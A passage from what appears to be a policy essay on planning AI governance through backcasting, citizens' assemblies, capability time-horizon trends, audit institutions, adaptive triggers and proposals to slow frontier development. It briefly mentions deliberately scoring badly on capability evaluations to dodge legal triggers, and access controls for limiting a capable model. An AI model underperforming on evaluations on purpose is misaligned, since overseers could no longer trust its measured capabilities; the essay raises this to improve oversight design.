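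1. **Citizens write visions.** A mixed group meets for a day or two to imagine life in 40 to 50 years. They share memories of how things have changed, look at pictures, collect ideas quickly and combine the best into stories. Each vision is about a page long and includes the hopes and worries behind it.
2. **Experts turn the visions into recommendations.** They look for the needs that the visions express and propose research or policies for the next 10 to 20 years.
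3. **Citizens check the recommendations.** They judge whether the experts have been loyal to the visions, and say which recommendations matter most.

In a project on ageing in Vienna, citizens imagined several generations living together, then began to worry about the cost to the city and made their ideas more modest. The facilitators suggested that financial help might be available in 40 years and told them that experts would deal with feasibility later. The citizens went back to describing how they wanted to live. The experts found a fear of social isolation in several of the visions, and recommended places where people could meet in person as well as technology to help older people at home.

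The separation doesn't always hold. Sotoudeh and Gudowsky have seen experts start to develop their own visions in the second step, which makes the recommendations less valid. To their credit, they report this even though they work at the Austrian institute that helped develop the method, but they don't compare the method with a process that mixed citizens and experts from the start.

An advantage of CIVISTI is that citizens don't have to agree on a single future, but experts then decide which needs the visions have in common. If one vision has robots caring for old people and another has neighbours doing it, an engineer might see a shared need for care, while a sociologist might see a disagreement about who should provide it. The third step is the main protection against experts interpreting the visions in whatever way is convenient, but it is also the least standardised.

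### Who sat on the AI panels?

The AI exercises relied mostly on people who already worked on the subject. Every participant in the Hungarian study was white, and all but one were men. The researchers call this a substantial limitation and say that, despite their efforts, the panel reflected who develops AI in Hungary. Lempert and colleagues report that most of the twelve people at the RAND workshop had earlier ties to RAND or the Long Run Institute, such as advisory board membership.

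There are good reasons to expect that a different panel would have changed the results, though nobody can say exactly how. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, cite studies showing that experts' foresight is prone to bias, and argue that people without specialist knowledge can point out aspects of everyday life that experts miss. For example, a hospital cleaner may know which tasks a robot would get wrong on a ward, while an AI researcher may know only that the robot passed its tests.

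### What members of the public say they want

Several organisations have recently asked ordinary people to discuss AI at length. A backcaster could use the conclusions of these discussions as part of an end state, although none of the discussions was a backcast.

The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) describes the Irish jury, and EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the Swiss assembly. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* covers an assembly in Snohomish County, Washington. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an American poll in which people discussed the issues before answering. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes a forum that Meta ran with the Stanford lab and several other companies. The Collective Intelligence Project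 ran an online dialogue across 69 countries.

| Deliberation | People | How they were chosen | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish jury, late 2024 | 24 | To represent the population | AI in healthcare |
| US poll, October 2025 | 202, plus 52 from Colorado | Across the country, with control groups for comparison | Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 | Weighted random draw among volunteers | AI in society |
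| Industry forum, November 2025 | 503 in India and the US | Representative sample | How people should use AI agents |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 40 | Random selection | The county government's use of AI |
| Global dialogue, 2026 | 1,103 | Online, not nationally representative | AI and democracy |

The Irish jury wanted strong legislation and made 25 recommendations, based on the belief that AI in healthcare should always work alongside humans. The Swiss assembly made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans, and help for people who have to change careers. Its members rejected an "all-AI" world, wanted everyone to be free not to use AI, and called for limits on what AI systems can decide by themselves. They summed this up as "AI, good servant, bad master". In Snohomish County, members each worked for about 25 hours and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed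 recommendations.

The Irish and Swiss groups both wanted people to stay in charge and the state to do more. These preferences are useful for drafting principles, but they fit very different futures. A country where AI reads every scan and a doctor signs the result could satisfy both groups, and so could one where doctors seldom use AI.

Figures published by the Swiss organisers show the limits of random selection. They wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Only 734 people answered the questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing and able to give up four days. The volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a university-level education and less likely to place themselves on the political right. The organisers weighted the final draw to correct for this, but overcorrected on education. People with a university-level education made up 44 percent of respondents, 49 percent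 of volunteers and 37.5 percent of the assembly. Weighting also could not show what the 6,266 people who never replied would have wanted. The EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject put off some people who didn't feel they knew enough about AI, and those are people whose views a public assembly is supposed to include.

Small assemblies are also poor at measuring opinion. If 40 people chosen perfectly at random vote 24 to 16 for a proposal, support in the whole population could plausibly be from 45 to 75 percent. If 503 people voted in the same proportions, the range would be about 56 to 64 percent. An assembly of 40 is more useful for learning which arguments persuade people once they have had time to think.

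Organisers influence the result through the questions they ask. The industry forum asked how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them, which encourages participants to look for uses. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) says more companies will join a second forum. The Swiss members chose their own issues, but an AI research centre hosted them, and one of their proposals was long-term research funding. They may well have proposed this without the host's influence, since 57 percent of the people surveyed trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10 percent trusted technology companies. A sceptic would still find the proposal more convincing if the host had nothing to gain from it.

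### Three groups, three futures and no winner

Even if the participants are representative, well informed and honest, and each of them knows exactly what they want, there may be no shared vision for the organiser to find.

Imagine an assembly choosing between three futures:

- **Tools:** Developers build only specialised AI tools, and nobody builds more general systems.
- **Public:** A single public body builds and runs the most capable AI.
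- **Open:** Anyone may download and run the most capable AI.

The assembly contains three groups of equal size.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears losing control of AI | Tools | Public | Open |
| Wants new cures quickly | Public | Open | Tools |
| Fears concentrated power | Open | Tools | Public |

Each ranking is reasonable. For instance, people who fear concentrated power would rather go without the most capable AI than let one body control it.

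If the assembly compares the futures in pairs, Tools beats Public by two groups to one, because only the group that wants cures prefers Public. Public beats Open by two to one, and Open beats Tools by two to one. So whichever future the assembly chooses, two thirds of its members would prefer a particular alternative. The French mathematician Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785.

A facilitator who compares two futures and then compares the winner with the third will always get a result, but that result depends on which two are compared first.

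| First comparison | Winner | Then compared with | "Shared vision" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools or Public | Tools | Open | Open |
| Public or Open | Public | Tools | Tools |
| Open or Tools | Open | Public | Public |

The future introduced last always wins. A facilitator who knew the groups' preferences could therefore choose the outcome by setting the agenda. Even without that knowledge, the facilitator's agenda would accidentally determine the outcome. The final vote would be two to one in either case, so the result would look like a clear mandate.

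Participants can also gain by voting against their real preferences. Suppose the first comparison is between Tools and Public. The group that fears losing control can see that if it votes for Tools, Tools will win and then lose to Open, the group's worst outcome. The group gets its second choice by voting for Public instead.

Cycles can't occur here if everyone places the three futures along the same line and likes each one less the further it is from their favourite. People who cared only about how tightly society should control AI might do this, with Public between Tools and Open. The cycle appears because the third group worries instead about who holds power, and so ranks Public, the middle option, last. Discussion can help if it leads people to see the choice in similar terms, but it can also make a cycle more likely, because a group that had thought only about safety may learn during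 the day that power matters too.

### One vision or several?

Instead of seeking a single vision, participants could publish all three futures with the number of people who preferred each, so that readers can see the disagreement. This may make a project less likely to succeed. Quist's two successful projects each had a single vision, though they also had other advantages, and a company can invest in one particular future much more easily than in a report that describes three.

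Lempert and colleagues suggest a way to reduce this problem. People will disagree about the ideal future, but imagining several futures can help them identify near-term policies that fit many of those futures. In the example, all three groups need reliable tests of what an AI system can do. Supporters of Tools need the tests to tell when a system has become too general, supporters of Public need them to run the most capable systems safely, and supporters of Open need them to learn what they are about to release. The assembly could recommend funding for these tests without choosing a future.

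Eventually, however, the visions call for different steps. Once a developer has a highly capable model ready, somebody has to decide whether anyone may download it, and no policy suits both Open and Tools. A group that keeps several visions should therefore identify that decision in advance and say who ought to make it. The group then gets some of the benefits of a single plan for the early years without pretending to agree about the later ones.

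Snohomish County's assembly avoided the problem differently, by approving each recommendation separately. This lets people who disagree about the distant future agree on what to do this year. But somebody still has to check whether the county can afford all 35 recommendations and whether any of them conflict.

### Visions held by powerful people

Most of the visions that influence AI policy don't come from assemblies. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), argue that a few dominant visions narrow the policies governments consider. They analyse one text from each of three camps:

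- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI more intelligent than people would probably wipe them out, wants governments to build an international "off switch".
- The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology and free markets to solve every material problem, and sees regulation as an obstacle.
- The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harm AI does now, wants technology to serve marginalised communities, who should be free to refuse it.

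According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy each proposes. Both writers also see traces of this thinking in policy, such as a 2023 US executive order that applied extra rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In their view, this threshold equated computing power with danger and left out harms to workers and the economy.

The evidence that the visions are narrow is stronger than the evidence that they narrow policy. Three texts can't represent three movements, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how the ideas reach policymakers. One of their own examples, Britain's AI Security Institute, is evidence against the visions narrowing policy. It studies catastrophic risks as well as bias and misuse, so a government can evidently draw on more than one camp.

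A good reply to the complaint itself is that people need some direction in order to act, and any direction rules things out. The semiconductor roadmap worked because companies agreed on one future and ignored others. A government without a preferred future still has to decide what to fund and permit, and it will probably follow whoever has the clearest plan.

Oldenburg and Papyshev propose a more pragmatic approach, in which governments judge policies by their practical consequences and adjust as they learn. This is sensible for a biased hiring system, because someone can measure the bias and correct it. It is much less reassuring to someone who thinks society might not recover from the first serious failure. The disagreement about visions is therefore partly about whether society will be able to correct its mistakes, which pragmatism doesn't settle.

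Another answer is to let the public form its own vision and to give it some power. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent assembly in Britain, and the campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants citizens' deliberation to be central to international governance. The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), arguing that an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and governments could slow the development of dangerous AI.

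Critics can object that nobody could vote such an assembly out and that it would have no police or courts to enforce its decisions. Supporters can answer that the public didn't elect the heads of AI companies either. The objection about enforcement is harder to answer, because an assembly independent of governments would still need their help to make companies comply.

### People who cannot take part

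Four days is a long time for someone who works shifts or looks after a parent. An online dialogue is easier to join, but the Collective Intelligence Project notes that participants in its dialogue needed reliable internet access. That dialogue also averaged only 16 people per country.

Random selection can easily miss small minorities. If a group makes up 2 percent of the population, an assembly of 40 has a 45 percent chance of including none of its members. The problem is worse for people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, such as disabled migrants. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026) reports that the EU-CIEMBLY research project has urged the European Union to take such combinations into account. Organisers can reserve places, but one disabled migrant is unlikely to represent the views of all the others.

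Children are often absent too. The Swiss organisers sent invitations to people aged 16 and over, but the age groups they list for the final assembly start at 18. The assembly's members said young people needed particular attention and should learn to use AI in a conscious and measured way. Some 16-year-olds would probably have agreed but might have had different ideas about what to do.

Future generations can't take part in the choice. Participants in the Georgia Basin project found 40 years a meaningful period but had little interest in the next 100. Robinson thinks 40 years works because people can picture their own children living then. That gives some protection to the next generation but very little to the one after it.

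The Japanese town of Yahaba tried to represent future generations by asking some residents to speak as people living in 2060. These residents proposed more ambitious changes than the groups that spoke for the present. The technique gets people to take the future seriously, but it can't reveal what people in 2060 will want, and participants can easily imagine descendants who share their opinions.

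It's safer to assume only that future people will want to be able to change what they inherit. Members who speak for them could focus on steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a dangerous model, and require stronger reasons for taking them. This rule still needs judgement, because some people would die waiting for a delayed medical system, and their descendants would never be born.

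## What happens when change is fast and nobody is in charge of the plan?

Even after people agree on a future and work out the steps to it, their plan depends on two assumptions. The speed assumption is that the world changes slowly enough for the steps to stay valid until people carry them out. The planner assumption is that some actor keeps both the goal and the power to pursue it for as long as the plan takes.

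One agency ran the Apollo programme, three presidents in a row kept its goal, and the physical problem of reaching the Moon stayed the same from 1961 to 1969. Planners who want a particular AI future have no single agency in charge, and the technology they are planning for changes every few months.

### How fast is AI improving?

METR, the organisation that examined Anthropic's internal data, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people, so the figure describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long an agent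 works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50 percent time horizon of GPT-5, a model from August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI models' time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

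The audit backcast set aside three years for building an institution. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double ten times in those three years and become 1,024 times longer, going from 27 hours to about 14 years of full-time human work. This is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether the rate will hold.

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth in three years |
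|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1,024 times |
| 7 months | 5.1 | 35 times |
| 12 months | 3 | 8 times |

The time horizon measurements are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current rate, time horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months, so even an error of that size would hardly change a ten-year plan.

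Equal multiples are not always equally hard to achieve, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises more steadily with each doubling within the range of the data, but that range does not extend to tasks that would take a person 14 years.

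A more serious doubt is whether the trend applies to ordinary work. METR's original tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can check the results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on such benchmarks with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. For the same models, at an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would equal only about 18 months of progress, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. Critics reply that employees may assign some impossible tasks, and that Anthropic may be ahead of both companies.

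Models also do less well when success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. But METR's rating of models on this work has risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

That result matters for the audit plan because auditors need valid tests before they can do anything else. If AI speeds up model building more than test design, the auditors fall further behind. The plan allows two years for developing tests. At the current rate, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that period, so the finished tests would have been tried mainly on much weaker models.

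A legal threshold based on computing power would also go out of date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given performance falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a model just above the original threshold with about a twenty-seventh of the computing power.

Other steps go out of date much more slowly. Whatever the models can do, a government will still need legal power, secure funding and independent auditors. Planners can start with these and leave the choice of tests and thresholds to people who can revise them every few months.

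### The audit plan with six years less

The original seven-year plan had to begin by 2029 to finish by the start of 2036. If models that need such audits arrive at the start of 2030, the latest start date becomes 2023.

| How the work is arranged | Years needed | Latest start for 2036 | Latest start for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, then the institution, then the law | 7 | 2029 | 2023 |
| Tests first, then the institution and the law together | 5 | 2031 | 2025 |
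| All three at once | 3 | 2033 | 2027 |

Only the last arrangement still fits, and it leaves no room for delay. It also ignores the reasons for the original sequence, so the audit body might open on time but lose its first case in court.

Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in November 2023, but did not give it the power to stop the release of an AI model. A country can therefore start one part of a plan on time and still miss the latest start date for another.

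An impossible start date is still useful because it forces the group to change something. The group could choose a more modest end state for 2030, such as having outside experts work inside every leading developer and able to tell the government what they find. Parts of this exist already. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee.

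The group could also accept being late. If it began the seven-year plan at the start of 2027, it would finish in 2034, four years after the models arrived. The audit body would then be useless if the first such model had caused an irreversible disaster. However, Genewein and colleagues think society may face a series of transformative changes, and a late audit body could still help with the remaining ones. A series of changes also makes it unwise to treat any end state as permanent, so the plan would need a date for reviewing whether audits were still the right tool.

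### When the third horizon arrives early

Companies that use the original three horizons model have faced a similar problem. Some assigned a delivery time to each horizon: 3 to 12 months for improvements to existing products, 24 to 36 months for extensions of the business, and 36 to 72 months for disruptive products. In 2019, Blank warned against such schedules because disruptive products could by then arrive as quickly as improvements to existing ones.

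Mehrdad Baghai, who co-wrote the original model, replied in a comment on Blank's article that he and his co-authors never meant the timing to be fixed. The third horizon might be 10 to 20 years away for a forestry company and 18 months away for a chip maker. Companies should shorten the horizons as their industry speeds up.

This answer works for a company that can change its budget every quarter. It is less helpful to a society, because courts, schools and legislatures can't speed up their work to the same degree. A single AI model can also affect several horizons at once. A new release might improve autocomplete in an old code editor and also make it possible to run a business with no programmers.

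10x100's *When the Horizons Collapse* claims that changes which once took twenty years now take three to five, so institutions have to keep essential services running, manage the transition and decide what should eventually replace the present system, all at the same time. The essay offers no measurements to support the figure, but its advice fits the later version of the method, which already treated the horizons as ways of thinking rather than periods of time.

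It is hard to find enough people to do all three jobs. In a school, the same teachers would have to teach this year's pupils, try out AI tutors and work out what exams are for. The H2+ and H2− labels also need more frequent checks. If a group reviews its labels once a year, a tool could already do something quite different from the early version the group judged.

### Who keeps the goal?

A plan that runs from 2029 to 2036 has to survive three American congressional elections. Suppose supporters have an 80 percent chance of keeping enough influence to continue after each one. The chance of getting through all three is then about 51 percent. A plan that ran from 2027 to 2030 would face only one. Doing everything at once makes the work harder, but it gives opponents fewer chances to cancel it.

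American policy has already changed direction within a single presidency. In 2025, opponents of state AI laws tried to override them without replacing them with federal rules. The attempt stalled, and the White House and its allies in Congress revived it in June 2026. Yet by that fall, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended measures similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift again soon (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

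An audit plan that builds on the Illinois law could lose its starting point if a federal law overrode that law. Amodei wants any federal bill to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. That would make the plan less dependent on one legislature, but developers would have to comply with more than one set of rules.

Governments can keep a goal for decades if the early steps give people a reason to defend it. Germany's payments for renewable electricity lasted through several changes of government partly because thousands of households and farmers came to depend on them. Audit firms, and the insurers and banks that use audit results, could come to defend independent audits in the same way. They might also keep defending the audits after the audits had stopped being useful.

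Competing companies can each want a safer future and still act against it. According to Amodei, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei proposes a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and rivals then become more interested in those practices. If this works, a goal can spread through an industry without anyone being in charge.

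The mechanism is plausible for a practice that helps with recruitment and requires little sacrifice, but much weaker for one that means giving up the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic has to race toward superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and so encourages others to join both races. Amodei partly agrees, acknowledging that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the competition and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

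### When AI does some of the planning

AI systems now do part of the AI research that the plan is supposed to govern. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. A planner who sets a date for a new law therefore risks AI development speeding up before the law is in place.

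AI also affects what planners know. Genewein and colleagues, who mostly work at Google DeepMind, begin their report by encouraging readers to have an AI assistant summarise it. They then tell the assistant which arguments to include and which lists not to shorten. This is open and probably helpful, but a minister who reads only the summary may not realise that the writers influenced what it emphasised.

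The risk is greater if a group uses AI to write the backcast. Ten participants who consult the same model may arrive with similar visions, and the model's developer may have an interest in the result. A group planning AI audits could reduce this risk by writing its own goals before consulting a model, using models from competing developers, and asking each model for the strongest argument against the plan. It should also record which steps came from a model so that people can check them.

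### The case that society will change slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that fast progress in AI doesn't necessarily mean fast change in society. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Adoption takes time because people have to learn new habits, companies have to reorganise and regulators have to decide what is safe. They therefore expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and especially slowly in work where mistakes are dangerous.

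The software studies partly support them, since programmers using AI wrote far more code but released only moderately more software. A hospital that takes three years to approve a new system won't approve it a thousand times faster just because its underlying model has improved.

If this view is right, backcasting suits AI much better than the time-horizon data suggest. Planners could use something close to Robinson's horizon of 20 to 100 years, wait for tests before training auditors, and correct mistakes as they appeared. They would also have good reason not to rush, because a law that Congress wrote in a few months for a danger still twenty years away could protect today's largest developers and leave hospitals with rules for products that no longer exist.

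Falling prices could speed up adoption. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a given AI task falls by a factor of four each year, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. But price is only one of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Even if a diagnostic system is cheap, doctors still have to trust it and regulators have to allow it.

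The disagreement matters most for plans about what happens inside AI companies. A developer can use a new model for its own research without waiting for hospitals, schools or customers to adopt it. This counts as deployment under the audit plan, so slow adoption elsewhere gives auditors little extra time. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a capable model does not automatically have power, because its developer can limit what it may do and it still needs money, equipment and people's cooperation. That is a reason to include access controls in the plan, although somebody has to check that they work.

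A planning group therefore doesn't have to assume one speed of change for everything. It could reasonably backcast from twenty years out for schools and from three years out for the use of AI in AI research.

### Nearcasting

One way to plan without predicting ten years of progress is to assume that transformative AI will arrive soon, in a world otherwise much like today's, and ask how people should handle it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed this in 2022 and called it nearcasting. He imagined a company on the verge of building transformative AI and considered what the company could do with roughly the methods that already existed.

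In the audit example, a nearcaster would suppose that a dangerous model will be ready in six months. That leaves no time to found an institution, so the nearcaster would ask who could examine the model now. Evaluators such as METR could do some of the work, and a developer could give them access voluntarily. The main gap is that nobody has agreed what finding would delay the release or who would decide. A developer and its evaluators could put that in writing within weeks, whereas a group working back from 2036 might not reach the question for years.

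Nearcasts go out of date quickly, but repeating them takes little time. Their larger weakness is that they favour actions people can take immediately. A group that made a new nearcast every six months might never start an institution that takes three years to build, because each time it would conclude that there was no time. Planners need a longer backcast for such projects, even if they use nearcasts to decide what to do this year.

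### Adaptive pathways and their triggers

Planners can also prepare several pathways and agree in advance when to switch. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues describe one way to do this in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), using Dutch water management as their example. Planners identify the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goal. For instance, a dike might work until the sea has risen by half a metre, after which the country would need a higher dike or more room for water. Planners draw the possible sequences of measures like a metro map, start with measures that keep later options open, and choose which signals to watch for when deciding to prepare the next one.

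The signal has to come early enough to leave time for the work. This is fairly easy when the sea rises by a few millimetres a year, and much harder with AI. Suppose a government wants a safeguard in place before models can complete tasks that take a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 hours. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, it has to act at these levels:

| Time needed to prepare the safeguard | Growth in the meantime | When preparation must start |
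|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 630 hours |
| 1 year | 10 times | 200 hours |
| 3 years | 1,024 times | 2 hours |

GPT-5 passed the two-hour mark in August 2025. A government that needed three years to prepare should have started then, when the danger would have looked remote to most legislators. A government that can prepare faster can use a later trigger, but evaluators must be able to measure when that trigger is reached. A 200-hour trigger requires tasks that take a skilled person five weeks, and someone has to pay people to attempt them.

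The choice of measure can also decide whether the trigger has been reached. By Naam's comparison, OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80 percent success was only about 12 minutes around September 2026. A company that wanted to avoid new duties could cite that figure instead of METR's. Legislators would have to name the measure, the evaluator and the required success rate beforehand, and allow for correcting the measure if developers learned to score badly on purpose.

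In July 2026, 46 people from AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations met for a workshop in Washington. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that some groups wanted expanded unemployment insurance with a trigger, so that it would start automatically when certain conditions were met. Others replied that governments have historically built such policies only after a crisis. They may be right about when legislators act, but it is easier to use a crisis to pass a policy if a draft with a trigger is ready.

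For irreversible steps, such as publishing a model for anyone to download, adaptive planners need rules from the start and can't wait for a trigger.

### Robust decision making

Participants in the same workshop also tried another approach, looking for actions that make sense in several futures. They considered a slow future for 2030, in which AI causes disruption gradually, and a fast one, in which jobs disappear before new ones appear. They then worked backward to what people should do in 2026 in either case.

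Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed, is a more systematic version. Analysts test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and change the plan to cope with them. They often judge options by regret, which is how much worse an option does than the best one for that future. The invented scores below illustrate this with options for helping people who lose their jobs.

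| Option | Score in the slow future | Score in the fast future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a new programme | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Expand existing programmes | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Rely on emergency payments | 4 | 7 | 5 |

Expanding existing programmes is close to the best option in both futures, though it is the best in neither. Workshop participants reasoned similarly when they proposed building on Medicare and Social Security in case there was no time to create something new.

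A robust option can still be inadequate. Many participants felt uneasy that their proposals were not enough for the disruption in the fast future. Low regret means only that the other options on the list were not much better, and the list may be missing an option that would have worked.

The method also needs believable simulations, and nobody can model how governments, companies and AI systems will respond to one another as well as water engineers can model rivers. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) began its AI scenarios with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These give 512 combinations of answers, and the team used its own judgement to discard most of them. A plan that is robust across the remaining futures may fail in one that the analysts discarded as implausible. The team also had to keep updating the scenarios as AI changed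 during the project, which ran from August 2024 to April 2025.

### Slowing the technology

The other repairs help planners keep up with AI, but some people would rather slow AI development itself. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on reducing the risks could catch up.

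Under Amodei's more specific November proposal, a developer that trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has said it will voluntarily try a 14-day version.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, estimated how much time this would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. The figures are the middle of a wide range.

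| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial in such a close race. In Lifland's model, this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continued in the meantime, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Both assessments can be right, since a company can lose a valuable lead in six weeks while the field hardly slows.

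The seven-year version of the audit plan missed its latest start date by four years, and the 60- to 90-day wait would recover only a few months of that. Lifland therefore wants a pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, with a slower race as the fallback if China refuses. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. The main dispute is over how long it takes to make very capable AI safe. If it takes many years, as Lifland believes, the United States' lead over China is too short for it to slow down alone.

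Slowing AI would make the speed assumption more realistic, but only somebody with authority over every leading developer could do it. Slowing AI therefore relies on the planner assumption even more than the original backcast did. A single company can keep a 14-day wait in place only as long as it is willing to accept the disadvantage, and a single country can enforce a longer wait only on developers it can reach.

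A short wait could still be worth introducing for what it makes possible later. To enforce it, an agency would need to know when a model had finished training, judge whether it was much more capable, and check how the developer was using it, and auditors need the same abilities. If the law let the agency extend the wait until specified tests were ready, a developer in a hurry would have a reason to help pay for them.
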